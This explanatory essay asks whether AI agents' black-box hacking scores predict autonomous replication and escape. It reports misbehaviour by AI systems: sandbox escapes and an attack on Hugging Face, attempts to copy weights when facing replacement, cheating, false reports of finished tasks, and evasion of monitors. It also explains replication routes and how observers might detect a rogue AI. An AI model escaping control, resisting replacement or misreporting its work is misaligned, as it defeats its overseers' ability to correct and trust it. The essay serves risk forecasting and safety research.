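# Black-box hacking skill as a warning sign of autonomous replication and escape by AI

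## The question and the terms it uses

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools such as a command line or a web browser. It can then work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Agents are now good at several kinds of task, including breaking into computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and that the best models completed about half two years later. In AISI's tests in 2026, a version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview carried out complete attacks on two simulated networks, including one that no model had solved before.

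These results bear on a worry about losing control of AI systems. If a model can break into a network it has never seen, should we expect that it could soon escape its operators' computers, copy itself to other machines and keep running there without human help? This is a concern because, as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, defenders cannot contain a self-spreading agent at a single point and would have to disable every copy.

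Testers can score hacking skill in a closed laboratory as often as they like, whereas a full test of replication would mean letting a model loose on the internet. It would therefore be useful if hacking skill were a leading indicator of replication, a measurement that changes before the event people want to predict. Such an indicator can fail by missing a real danger or by raising a false alarm. Its sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases in which it raises no alarm. If nearly every new model hacks well and hardly any can replicate, treating a high hacking score as a warning will miss few dangerous models but raise many false alarms.

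### Flaws, attacks and tests

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets a person or program do something they should not be able to do. An exploit uses that flaw to gain access or control. Turning a known flaw into a working exploit takes skill of its own. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, describes ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) in which the agent starts from a reported vulnerability and must turn it into an exploit. The best model in the May 2026 results failed on most of the 898 problems.

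Some vulnerabilities are zero-days, meaning that the software's maintainers do not yet know about them and so have not fixed them. This matters for forecasts about AI because prompt software updates will stop an agent that relies on published flaws, but not one that finds new ones.

A single exploit is rarely enough for an attacker to reach their goal. An exploit chain joins several exploits or other steps so that each makes the next possible. For example, a flaw in a website may give access to one machine, and a password stored there may give access to another. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* used a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. An agent with a 95% chance of success at each of 32 independent steps, and no retries, would complete the chain about 19% of the time. With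 a 99% chance at each step, it would do so about 72% of the time. Real agents do retry, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how a small gain in reliability can turn a model that seldom completes an attack into one that usually does.

How much the attacker knows beforehand also varies. The security glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *black box testing* as testing that assumes no knowledge of the target's internal structure, and white-box testing as testing that assumes explicit and substantial knowledge of it. In IEEE's *Penetration Testing*, a black-box tester receives only the target's identity, while a white-box tester receives documentation, network diagrams and source code. Grey-box testing falls between the two. The tester might start with an ordinary user's account, as a disloyal employee would.

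A stranger's network is a black box to a model that reaches it from outside, so black-box skill is the natural thing to look at if the worry is that a model will spread across the internet. An attack on the model's own developer is closer to the grey-box case, because an agent that already runs inside a company's systems starts with some access and some view of its surroundings.

A penetration test is an authorised attack that an organisation commissions to find its weaknesses before someone else does. It need not be black-box. Under the NIST definition reproduced in Open Risk Manual's *Penetration Testing*, assessors use all available documentation, including source code. When a vendor reports that its AI did well in a penetration test, it is therefore worth asking what the AI was given at the start.

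Researchers use cyber ranges to watch a whole attack without harming anyone. NIST's *Cyber Ranges* describes these as interactive simulations of an organisation's network, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet. People have long trained on them, and AISI also uses them to test AI agents. It gives an agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and leaves the agent to pursue it over many steps.

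### Replication and escape

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights, suitable chips and the necessary software can run the model. An agent also needs a scaffold (some researchers say harness), the program that connects the model to its tools, so a working copy of an agent consists of the model and the scaffold.

Autonomous replication means that a model obtains computing power, installs working copies of itself there and keeps them running without human help. AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests for this ability, splits it into obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing the copies and holding on to the machines. Other definitions differ enough to change what a headline about "self-replicating AI" means. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, counts copying a local file as self-replication,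 though it describes copying to a second machine as much more complex and more relevant to risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for copying code and weights to new hardware. It judged in February 2026 that models could not yet reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks required to rent cloud computers.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a still stricter term, "rogue replication", in which agents copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown. The resulting population outlives its original task and runs without authorisation. A model could pass the file-copying test repeatedly and still be far from rogue replication.

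Escape, as distinct from replication, means that a model acts outside the computing environment its operators meant to keep it in. Testers usually confine a model to a sandbox, an environment cut off from their other systems and from the public internet. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped one during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. Mythos Preview had also escaped a sandbox earlier that year. Air and colleagues point out that the Mythos incident involved no transfer of weights and no replication.

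Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on their own servers and let customers use the models over the internet. If such a model breaks into an outside machine, it sends commands to that machine but keeps running on the company's servers. This kind of escape may do real damage, but the company can still switch the model off.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run, so copying it to a new machine requires no break-out. The remaining obstacle to autonomous replication by an open-weight agent is getting machines and keeping them. The same would be true of a closed model whose weights someone had stolen.

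### Capability and propensity

Air and colleagues divide self-replication into capability, which is whether a system can succeed if it tries, and propensity, which is whether it seeks to replicate. The same division applies to hacking and escape. A model may be able to break into a hospital's network but never do so unasked, or it may try every day to leave its sandbox without succeeding.

A hacking score measures capability. In a cyber range, somebody has told the agent to attack and has supplied the network. AISI made this clear when it published its results for Mythos Preview. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that the model carried out its attacks when "explicitly directed and given network access to do so".

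A raw score can mislead even as a measure of capability. AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block them, so a poor result may mean that the model could not do the task or that its safeguards stopped it. Testers therefore often run a safeguards-off test, with the misuse filters disabled. OpenAI disabled certain safeguards in the July 2026 evaluations so that the results would reflect what the models could do. A determined misuser can come close to the safeguards-off score. By late 2025, AISI's testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried, and the output they then got was nearly as accurate as that of a similar model without safeguards.

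Propensity is harder to pin down because it depends on the situation in which researchers put the model. AISI's trends report defined self-replication as something models do without an explicit prompt, and found no evidence that any model had attempted it spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite two earlier studies that seem to conflict with this. In one, more than half of the tested models attempted to replicate under operational pressure. In the other, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. The findings are compatible if "spontaneously" excludes situations that experimenters built to give the model a motive, as it probably does. The RepliBench team at AISI drew a stronger conclusion from similar studies, that models may be kept from replicating in the wild more by a lack of ability than by a lack of motivation. If so, most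 of the warning that a model might replicate would come from capability tests.

The July incident, however, makes it difficult to leave propensity out. OpenAI first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem. By September, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company had traced it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning strategies at odds with what their developers intended, to solve hard tasks. Hacking skill made the intrusion possible, but it happened because the models were ready to go outside the task, which hacking scores don't measure.

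### The 2023 report on autonomous replication

The idea of testing for all this in advance traces fairly clearly to *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a study published by the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The team, then known as ARC Evals and now as METR, described its purpose as early warning of dangerous capabilities and called the study a pilot. The study named the capability "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) and proposed measuring and forecasting it to help decide how much security and monitoring a model needs. AI companies later took up the idea in their danger thresholds but have since partly dropped it.

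Kinniment and colleagues counted a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it could do four things by itself: make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install and improve its own weights and scaffold on new systems, and change course when a strategy fails. They deliberately left out escape because a model's weights might leak or be stolen, and they wanted the threshold to remain useful for judging the risk in that case. They did not require hacking either. Their definition lists cybercrime as one possible source of income, alongside freelance work, so a model could in principle meet the threshold by earning money legally and renting a server. Air and colleagues, by contrast, include hacking a target in their definition of self-replication. This means better hacking brings a model closer to replication almost by definition, whereas the link is an open empirical question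 under the 2023 definition from Kinniment and colleagues.

The team built four agents, three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a file system. One of the hardest was to obtain a student's university login with a deceptive email. The student had consented, and a human overseer intercepted the messages. When an agent refused a step, the overseers overrode the refusal because they wanted to test only the agents' ability, not their willingness.

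Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks that they believed were easier than ARA. An agent that could replicate in the real world should have been able to do most or all of them, so widespread failure would be good evidence that the agents were not capable of ARA. Success would be much weaker evidence of that ability. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they often made sensible plans for the others. In the email task, one agent researched the wrong person, who had the same name as the student, and then got stuck trying to sign up for web hosting. Another agent, which had to make sure that its own program always restarted after a crash, issued a command that would have shut the program down if it had been running on the same machine. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from capable of ARA.

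They were much less sure about the next generation. Better scaffolds, larger models or further training could change the results. For example, the released GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed three more of the tasks than a pre-release version. They also knew of no evidence that performance on tests of this kind improves smoothly as models grow, and extrapolating from one generation to the next would require such evidence.

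The caution was justified, and the scores are now out of date. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of AISI's replication tests, but by the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60%. The definition and the method have held up better than the results. However, none of the 12 tasks in the 2023 suite required an agent to find or exploit a software vulnerability. The email task, which relied on deceiving a person, came closest to hacking. The others ranged from looking up a figure on Wikipedia to setting up an open-source language model on a cloud server, and for most tasks the team gave the agents account credentials at the start.

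## Why hacking skill might predict replication and escape, and why it might not

A model could meet the 2023 definition of replication without hacking anything, so a link between hacking skill and replication needs an argument. There are three possible arguments. Breaking into a machine may be one of the steps by which a model escapes or copies itself. Hacking and replication may draw on the same general skills, such as planning and recovering from mistakes. Or hacking may develop earlier than replication because developers train and test for it first. Any of these could be true without the others, and each would need different evidence to support it.

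### Breaking in as one step

The case for hacking skill as a predictor is clearest for escape, because a model in a well-built sandbox has to find a flaw to get out, and a model whose weights sit on a protected server has to defeat the protection to copy them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists cyberattacks among the capabilities that could undermine human control. But it also lists planning, persuasion, evading oversight, and earning or seizing money and computing power.

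AISI derived the four abilities that RepliBench covers using a version of fault tree analysis, a safety engineering method that starts from a feared failure and works back to the conditions that would cause it. Replication requires all four abilities, but some can be achieved in several ways. Hacking matters most for obtaining the weights, where one task is to copy them off a server with security measures of varying strength. Some tasks for obtaining computing power, such as signing up for a cloud account, involve no break-in.

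If a route consists of steps that must succeed in order, the chance of completing it is a product:

P(whole route) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a model breaks into its target 50% of the time and, once inside, completes all the other steps (moving the weights, starting the copy, keeping it running) 5% of the time. Its overall success rate is 2.5%. If a new version breaks in 90% of the time but is otherwise no better, the overall rate rises only to 4.5%, and even perfect hacking couldn't raise it above 5%. If the new version instead still breaks in 50% of the time but completes the other steps 50% of the time, the overall rate rises to 25%.

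An increase from 2.5% to 4.5% is small in absolute terms, but it is an 80% increase, which can decide whether a population of copies grows or dies out. Suppose each copy in the invented example makes 30 attempts before somebody shuts it down. At 2.5%, it leaves 0.75 successors on average and the population dies out, whereas at 4.5% it leaves 1.35 and the population grows. So hacking skill still matters when the bottleneck is elsewhere, but the effect of better hacking depends on the other steps, which a hacking score does not measure.

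The "given that" in the formula also matters, because multiplying average success rates can give the wrong answer. Imagine ten models, five of which always complete both steps of a two-step route and five of which never complete either. The average success rate is 50% at each step, so multiplying the averages gives 25%, but the true average for the whole route is 50%. Multiplying can also overestimate success. The machines that are easiest to break into may be old or cheap ones without the chips a large model needs, in which case success at the first step makes success at the next less likely.

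Testing each step separately, as the 12 tasks of 2023 did, therefore gives one-sided evidence, because a model that passes every test may still fail to put the steps together. A better test of whether hacking is the bottleneck would be to run the same replication task twice, once requiring the agent to break in and once giving it working access. If giving it access greatly raises the success rate, hacking was the bottleneck. If access makes little difference, something else is the obstacle. There is already some reason to suspect that something other than hacking limits certain models. Nearly all the models that Air and colleagues tested often broke into easy targets, but they differed widely in how often they then produced a working copy.

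### Routes that need no exploit

According to Air and colleagues, METR introduced rogue replication in 2024 as a threat model, an account of how a particular danger could come about. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) draws on METR's work and lists much the same abilities as the 2023 definition, so an agent might use hacking while replicating but would not strictly need it.

An essay on the web forum LessWrong, *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, describes a route to replication that requires no exploit. The agent opens a cloud account, pays for a machine and installs its weights there to run another copy. If a suitable chip costs $1 an hour to rent, the agent mainly needs to earn $1 an hour steadily. Anything above that pays for more copies, and their number could grow exponentially for a while, although the essay predicts that growth would eventually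 level off. Getting the weights is no obstacle if the model is open-weight. Casper and colleagues point to existing projects in which agents earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running.

If replication happens this way, a warning system based on hacking scores could miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but good at paid online work.

Replicating agents might not get far. A commenter replying to the essay, which came out before METR's threat model, argued that they would have to live at the fringes of society, constantly fighting people's attempts to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' models, with far less computing power. The commenter thought that superintelligent systems could manage this, but that for models closer to human ability, subversion of important institutions was a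 more serious danger. Millions of deliberately deployed models will be better placed to do that than replicating agents.

The two halves of this reply bear differently on METR's model. The point about keeping up with the leading companies is a good reason to doubt that rogue agents would take over the world, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they would survive, because they could be a nuisance or run scams without being at the frontier. The point about detection does apply to survival, and METR already includes evading shutdown in its threat model.

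Another commenter objected that companies will run their own agents, letting them rent servers and start new instances while keeping the power to switch them off. Competition among these agents would push the price of AI services towards the cost of computing power, leaving too little profit to sustain a rogue agent. This seems plausible for routine work, but an agent that steals computing power doesn't have to pay for it. The objection therefore strengthens the component argument, because the harder it is for a rogue agent to earn money legitimately, the more its replication depends on hacking.

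The first commenter also claimed that researchers introduced autonomous replication mainly as a benchmark that roughly correlates with other dangers and is easier to measure, and that people later mistook it for a threat in its own right. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* similarly counts replication among the warning signs that an AI can undermine human control. If replication is itself a warning sign, a hacking score is one step further removed from the danger. Suppose that hacking correlates with replication at 0.6, that replication correlates with the eventual danger at 0.6, and that hacking and the danger are related only through replication. The correlation between hacking and the danger would then be 0.36.

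### What an intruder still has to do

An agent that has broken into a machine, or rented one, still has to keep its copies running. When AISI introduced RepliBench in 2025, the models it tested were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at a simulated identity check like those banks use, and they struggled to set up copies that kept running reliably. AISI expected the identity check to become much easier for later models as image generation improved, so relying on that barrier would be unwise.

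Task length is another obstacle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found in February that agents lost track of their progress on longer tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected problems. Grey and Segerie cite a METR estimate that GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% chance of completing software tasks about two hours and 17 minutes long, while autonomous replication would require tasks lasting weeks. Those figures are already old, and the length of task that agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so this obstacle may not last long either.

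An escaped AI would also have to stay undetected. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security and open-source intelligence about how outsiders might spot an AI system beyond human control. The interviewees had most confidence in one lead, network traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models. An agent has to send its reasoning through such a provider unless it runs on its own hardware, where outsiders can see much less. Hacking skill probably helps an agent avoid detection, because human intruders also have to hide. But a test that ends when the agent reaches its target does not measure how long it could have stayed there undetected.

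METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also distinguishes between starting and lasting. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR judged that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. It expected robustness to increase substantially within months.

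### Shared skills

Hacking scores might predict replication even where replication needs no exploit, because hacking and replication require the same abilities. To break into an unfamiliar network, an agent has to plan, notice when the plan is failing and try something else, often over hundreds of actions. An agent setting itself up on a rented server has to do much the same. Kinniment and colleagues included this ability to change course in their definition, and a model that lacks it is unlikely to get far in a multi-step attack.

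This is probably the best argument for using hacking as an indicator, since it doesn't depend on which route a model takes. But if hacking predicts replication because both require planning and persistence, then a long programming or system administration task should predict replication about as well, and perhaps better, because installing a model on a server is itself system administration.

If hacking skill and the ability to replicate and escape are correlated because both depend on general skills, the correlation can also break when a developer changes hacking skill directly. Training a model intensively on hacking exercises may raise its hacking score without changing its ability to run a business or maintain servers. Removing hacking material from the training data may lower the score but leave the general skills intact, so a low score could wrongly suggest that the risk is low.

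To check for a common cause, researchers would need to test many models on hacking, replication tasks that involve no hacking, and ordinary long tasks. If there is a common cause, hacking should correlate with replication, but the correlation should mostly disappear among models that are equally good at ordinary long tasks. If it persists, hacking has some more specific connection with replication. If hacking and replication don't correlate at all, the argument fails. The models should also be of similar age. Newer models are better at almost everything, so nearly any two scores will rise together over the years, even if they are unrelated.

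### Which comes first

The timing argument is that progress in hacking should show up before progress in replication because of what developers choose to work on. Customers pay for models that write code and find bugs in it, and hacking tests are easy to score because the agent either retrieves the hidden data or does not. A full replication test requires several machines, very large files and hours of running time.

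But hacking skill can show up sooner than replication skill either because models acquire it earlier or because testers look for it earlier. It gives real warning only if models acquire it earlier. If models gain both skills together and testers check for hacking more often, the testers could get the same notice by running replication tests more often.

I am not convinced that models learn to hack before they learn the skills needed to replicate. Much of replication consists of renting a server, installing software and starting a program. Customers also pay for models that can do these tasks, and AISI found that models were already strong at some of them in 2025. Nor is it clear that testers started with hacking, since ARC Evals was testing skills relevant to replication in 2023, the year AISI began its evaluations.

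A dated record of test results for successive models from several developers would settle whether hacking skill gives early warning of replication. Testers would note when each line of models first passed a fixed hacking test and when it first passed a fixed replication test. If the hacking pass consistently came first, that would support the argument and provide an estimate of the lead time. If the order varied, or if both passes usually came with the same release, there would be little or no lead time. An easy hacking test paired with a hard replication test will make hacking appear to come first even if it doesn't, so the gap should hold up across several levels of difficulty.

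### Ability without inclination

All three arguments concern what models can do. METR organised its risk assessment around means (the harmful actions an agent could take), motive (whether it might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards in place). A hacking score is evidence about means and, to some extent, opportunity, because better hackers can defeat more safeguards. It provides little direct evidence about motive.

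80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that developers train models to be very aggressive about solving problems, or at least about convincing people that they have solved them. A model may therefore take extra computing power because it would help with a hard task, without having anything like a desire to survive. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest evaluation tasks. The training that improves a model's results on hard problems may also make it more willing to break rules, so capability and propensity are less separate than they seem.

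The closest thing to a tested indicator that includes motive is in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026). Huang, Zhang and colleagues used 29 evaluation tasks to score 13 models on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and evasion of monitoring, then multiplied the three scores. They also ran the models through 400 simulated cases, counting a case as a failure only if the model completed a harmful objective and a monitoring model failed to notice. The combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates, and a weaker correlation of 0.57 across individual models and scenarios.

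Capability alone did not explain the differences. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed considerably more often, which Huang and colleagues say is because the two models differed in how well they evaded monitoring. In the Qwen models, switching on extended reasoning increased both capability and misaligned motives, which is some evidence that the two can rise together, at least within one model family.

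The 0.84 correlation deserves some caution. With 13 models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. That interval assumes the models are independent, but five of them belong to the Qwen family. Huang and colleagues also built each scenario from the same kinds of motive, capability and evasion that went into the score, so some correlation was to be expected. Hacking was only one of three elements of capability, alongside autonomy and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The study supports measuring motive and evasion as well as ability, but it does not show that hacking by itself predicts anything.

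### What a good indicator needs

A warning sign needs both sensitivity and specificity, but improving one can worsen the other. Suppose two of 20 models can replicate, and an alarm sounds for any model above a certain hacking score. If it sounds for 14 models, including the two dangerous ones, its sensitivity is 100%. But it stays silent for only six of the 18 harmless models, a specificity of 33%, and only one alarm in seven is correct. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but could miss a model that replicates by a route that requires little hacking.

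The warning also has to come early enough for people to act on it. Open-weight models allow some lead time regardless of hacking skill, because they are three to 12 months behind the best closed models, according to estimates cited by Casper and colleagues. If a closed model replicates in a laboratory, defenders may have roughly that long before anyone can download a model with the same ability. This is a reason to test replication directly in the best closed models. A hacking score would be useful only if it gave earlier or cheaper warning than those tests.

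An indicator should be hard to game. Developers can train a model for a well-known test, and a model can deliberately underperform. AISI saw models report finishing tasks they had not attempted, or identify the setting as a simulation and then refuse to continue. Indicators observed outside tests have similar problems. Bollinger and colleagues rated 12 observable traces of AI systems operating outside human control and gave the lowest detection value to continuous activity at an inhuman pace, because it is easy to mimic.

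Finally, a test needs headroom, the distance between current scores and the maximum. Once nearly every new model passes, the test can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from an ordinary one. Kinniment and colleagues had a related concern. They wanted their 12 tasks to have different obstacles, so that the results would not all change abruptly when a single ability improved. Results on a suite made up only of hacking problems could change in this way.

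It is difficult to check any indicator against these requirements because there are so few real cases. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies of it had conflicting results. None of the 19 studies gave strong reasons to expect its results to hold outside the laboratory, and researchers may never be able to responsibly run a study that does so for the most dangerous abilities. Estimates of sensitivity and specificity will therefore mostly come from laboratory replication, which is a proxy for replication and escape in the real world.

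### Whether the black-box condition adds anything

An agent attacking a black box has no source code to check its guesses against. It has to learn how the system works by probing it, and many of its attempts will fail for reasons it cannot see. Acting on the open internet is more like this than like analyzing source code. A provider may reject an account without explanation, or a new machine may have an unexpected configuration. Air and colleagues list finding vulnerabilities in previously unknown systems among the abilities that AI could add to an ordinary computer worm, a program that spreads by itself. If hacking and replication are connected by shared skills, black-box tests should therefore predict replication better than tests of code analysis do.

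The advantage may be only modest. Many machines on the internet run well-known software whose code is public, so an agent outside a test could often read the source. Even a test that withholds the code removes much of the uncertainty, because the agent can usually assume that somebody built the target to be solvable, and it may face no defenders. The advantage should be smaller still for escape from a developer's own systems, which is closer to the grey-box case.

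Testers could give the same models the same targets with and without source code, then compare how well each score predicts success at replication tasks that involve no hacking. The drop in score when the code is withheld may be more informative than either score, because it measures how much a model depends on having its surroundings described to it.

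## Benchmarks of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities

Most hacking scores that AI companies publish are not black-box scores, because the agent can usually read the target's source code and the testers often tell it what the flaw is. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one of the most widely quoted benchmarks, uses 1,507 vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed in 188 software projects. The agent has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The benchmark has four versions, which give the agent different amounts of help. In the hardest, the agent gets only the source code. The main version adds a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. An easier version also includes a record of the crash, and the easiest adds the developers' fix.

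The best agent in the 2025 study triggered 11.9% of the flaws in the main version. Success fell to 3.5% when agents had only the code, according to Koyalwar's *Watching Agents Work*. By June 2026, scores on the main version had risen to 81.8% for GPT-5.5, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI built for security work, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Several companies now claim more than 90% on the main version, which measures how often a model can reproduce a bug that somebody else has already found and described. The industry still mostly publishes results for that version, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*.

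Scores this close to the maximum also leave little room for better models to score higher. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that nearly saturated benchmarks had hidden how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

Other benchmarks give the agent more or less help than CyberGym does. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) provides an input that already triggers the flaw, while *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) provides the developers' fix. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) uses 40 flaws that carried cash rewards of $10 to $30,485, and varies the difficulty by changing how much information the agent gets. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions (Yan, *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores on SRE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can work out how a compiled program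 functions without its source code. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* gives the agent a real product with no planted flaw. The table lists the benchmarks roughly from most help to least.

| Benchmark | What the agent gets | What it has to do | Black-box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Source code, a description of a known flaw, an input that triggers it | Turn the flaw into an exploit | No |
| ExploitBench | Source code, a description of a known flaw, the developers' fix | Get as far as possible towards full control | No |
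| CyberGym (main version) | Source code, a description of a known flaw | Trigger the flaw | No |
| SRE-Bench | A compiled program | Work out its logic | Partly |
| Cybench | A puzzle with a planted flaw | Find and exploit the flaw | Depends on the puzzle |
| ProjectDiscovery audit | A website with a planted flaw | Find and exploit the flaw | Yes |
| FrontierCyber | A real system and a goal | Reach the goal by any flaw | Mostly |

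Models that perform similarly when they can read the source code may perform very differently without it. On ExploitBench, which provides the code, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and Claude Opus 5 scored 70%, according to OpenAI's launch figures. On SRE-Bench, which withholds it, they scored 55.9% and 12.5%. The missing code may not explain the whole gap, because the tasks differ in other ways and Claude models refuse some security work.

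### From a known flaw to a working exploit

ExploitGym goes a step further than CyberGym by requiring an exploit that runs code without permission. The agent proves success by retrieving a flag, a secret piece of text that it cannot reach by legitimate means. Of the 898 flaws, 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser) and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

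Wang and colleagues gave each agent one attempt of up to two hours at each flaw, with the misuse filters off and the target's standard defences disabled. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent used that particular flaw, and a second AI agent checked whether it had. The team then repeated the successful attempts with the defences switched on.

| Model | Flags captured through any flaw | Successes with the supplied flaw | Successes that survived the defences |
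|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

On the official measure, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, about 17%, and led GPT-5.5 by 37. If every flag counts, the lead shrinks to 16, because GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags through a flaw other than the supplied one. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. Less often, it decided that the supplied flaw was unusable and looked for another. The count of all flags is probably more relevant to escape, since an AI could get out through any flaw that works. However, that count may overstate the models' skill, because they may already know of published flaws in old versions of the software.

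Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues read the records and found that Opus 4.7 often judged a flaw impossible to exploit and stopped early. It averaged 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Some flaws in the set may really be impossible to exploit, in which case stopping was right. But Opus 4.6 captured four times as many flags, which suggests that persistence often helped. If so, Opus 4.7's lower score reflects both its hacking skill and how readily it gives up, and different instructions could quickly change the latter. A low score of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless.

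Refusals can lower a score in the same misleading way. Even with the filters off, GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 declined 23. The effect was probably small here, since GPT-5.4 would have solved only two more tasks if it had attempted those 36 and succeeded at its usual rate of about 6%. Filters had a much larger effect. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5's score fell from 120 to zero, and in 88% of cases the filters blocked it before it had taken any action. For forecasting replication, 120 is the relevant figure, because these filters run on the developer's servers and wouldn't apply to a copy running elsewhere.

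The filters also limit who can check a company's figures. Koyalwar wanted to include Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in an independent study, but the models refused the work, and Anthropic's verification process for security researchers did not fix this.

Standard defences stopped most of the exploits, though 45 of Mythos Preview's still worked. The four weakest models had no successes left, which widened the gap between the leaders and the rest. The kernel tasks also separated the models, with GPT-5.5 succeeding on 22, Mythos Preview on 12 and no other model on more than one. Wang and colleagues regard success on the kernel as an especially important sign of advanced ability, partly because an attacker there gets little feedback after a crash. Results on harder targets like these are more useful to a warning system than an overall average that includes easy ones.

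When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per task, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well past two hours. This longer experiment is more relevant to autonomy because an agent that replicates would need this sort of persistence.

OpenAI reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 42.4% of ExploitGym, or roughly 380 tasks. All the models in the May study together solved 239, even counting the six-hour runs. OpenAI set no time limit, so its figure is not strictly comparable with the two-hour scores, but it says that removing the usual six-hour limit made little difference.

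### ExploitBench and the problem of old bugs

Under pass-or-fail scoring, a model that nearly succeeds gets the same result as one that never gets started. Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench to avoid this. It covers 41 V8 bugs and divides the route to full control into 16 checkpoints, grouped into five stages. The agent must reach the flawed code, trigger the flaw, gain limited control inside the browser engine, extend that control beyond the engine's protective boundary and then run code of its choice. Unlike the main ExploitGym experiment, ExploitBench leaves the standard defences on. Each model had three tries at each bug, with up to 300 rounds of thinking and action per try.

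All nine models reached the flawed code on at least 38 of the 41 bugs, which is unsurprising because the developers' fix shows where it is. Mythos Preview gained full control on 18 bugs. GPT-5.5 did so on one, and only when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's own agent software. The other seven models never did. Of those seven, Claude Opus 4.7 triggered 24 bugs and gained limited control on 12, while Claude Haiku 4.5 triggered five and got no further. Both would score zero on a test of full control, but Opus 4.7 was clearly closer. The checkpoints are therefore more useful for early warning than a simple pass mark, because partial scores can rise before the first complete success.

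Prompting also affected the scores. In a separate set of runs, Lee and Brumley sent the agents reminders during the task, such as to keep going or to submit partial work. With reminders, the number of bugs on which GPT-5.5 gained limited control rose from 13 to 22, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 16 to 8, partly because technical errors cut short more of its runs. A difference of a few bugs between two models may therefore come from the test set-up.

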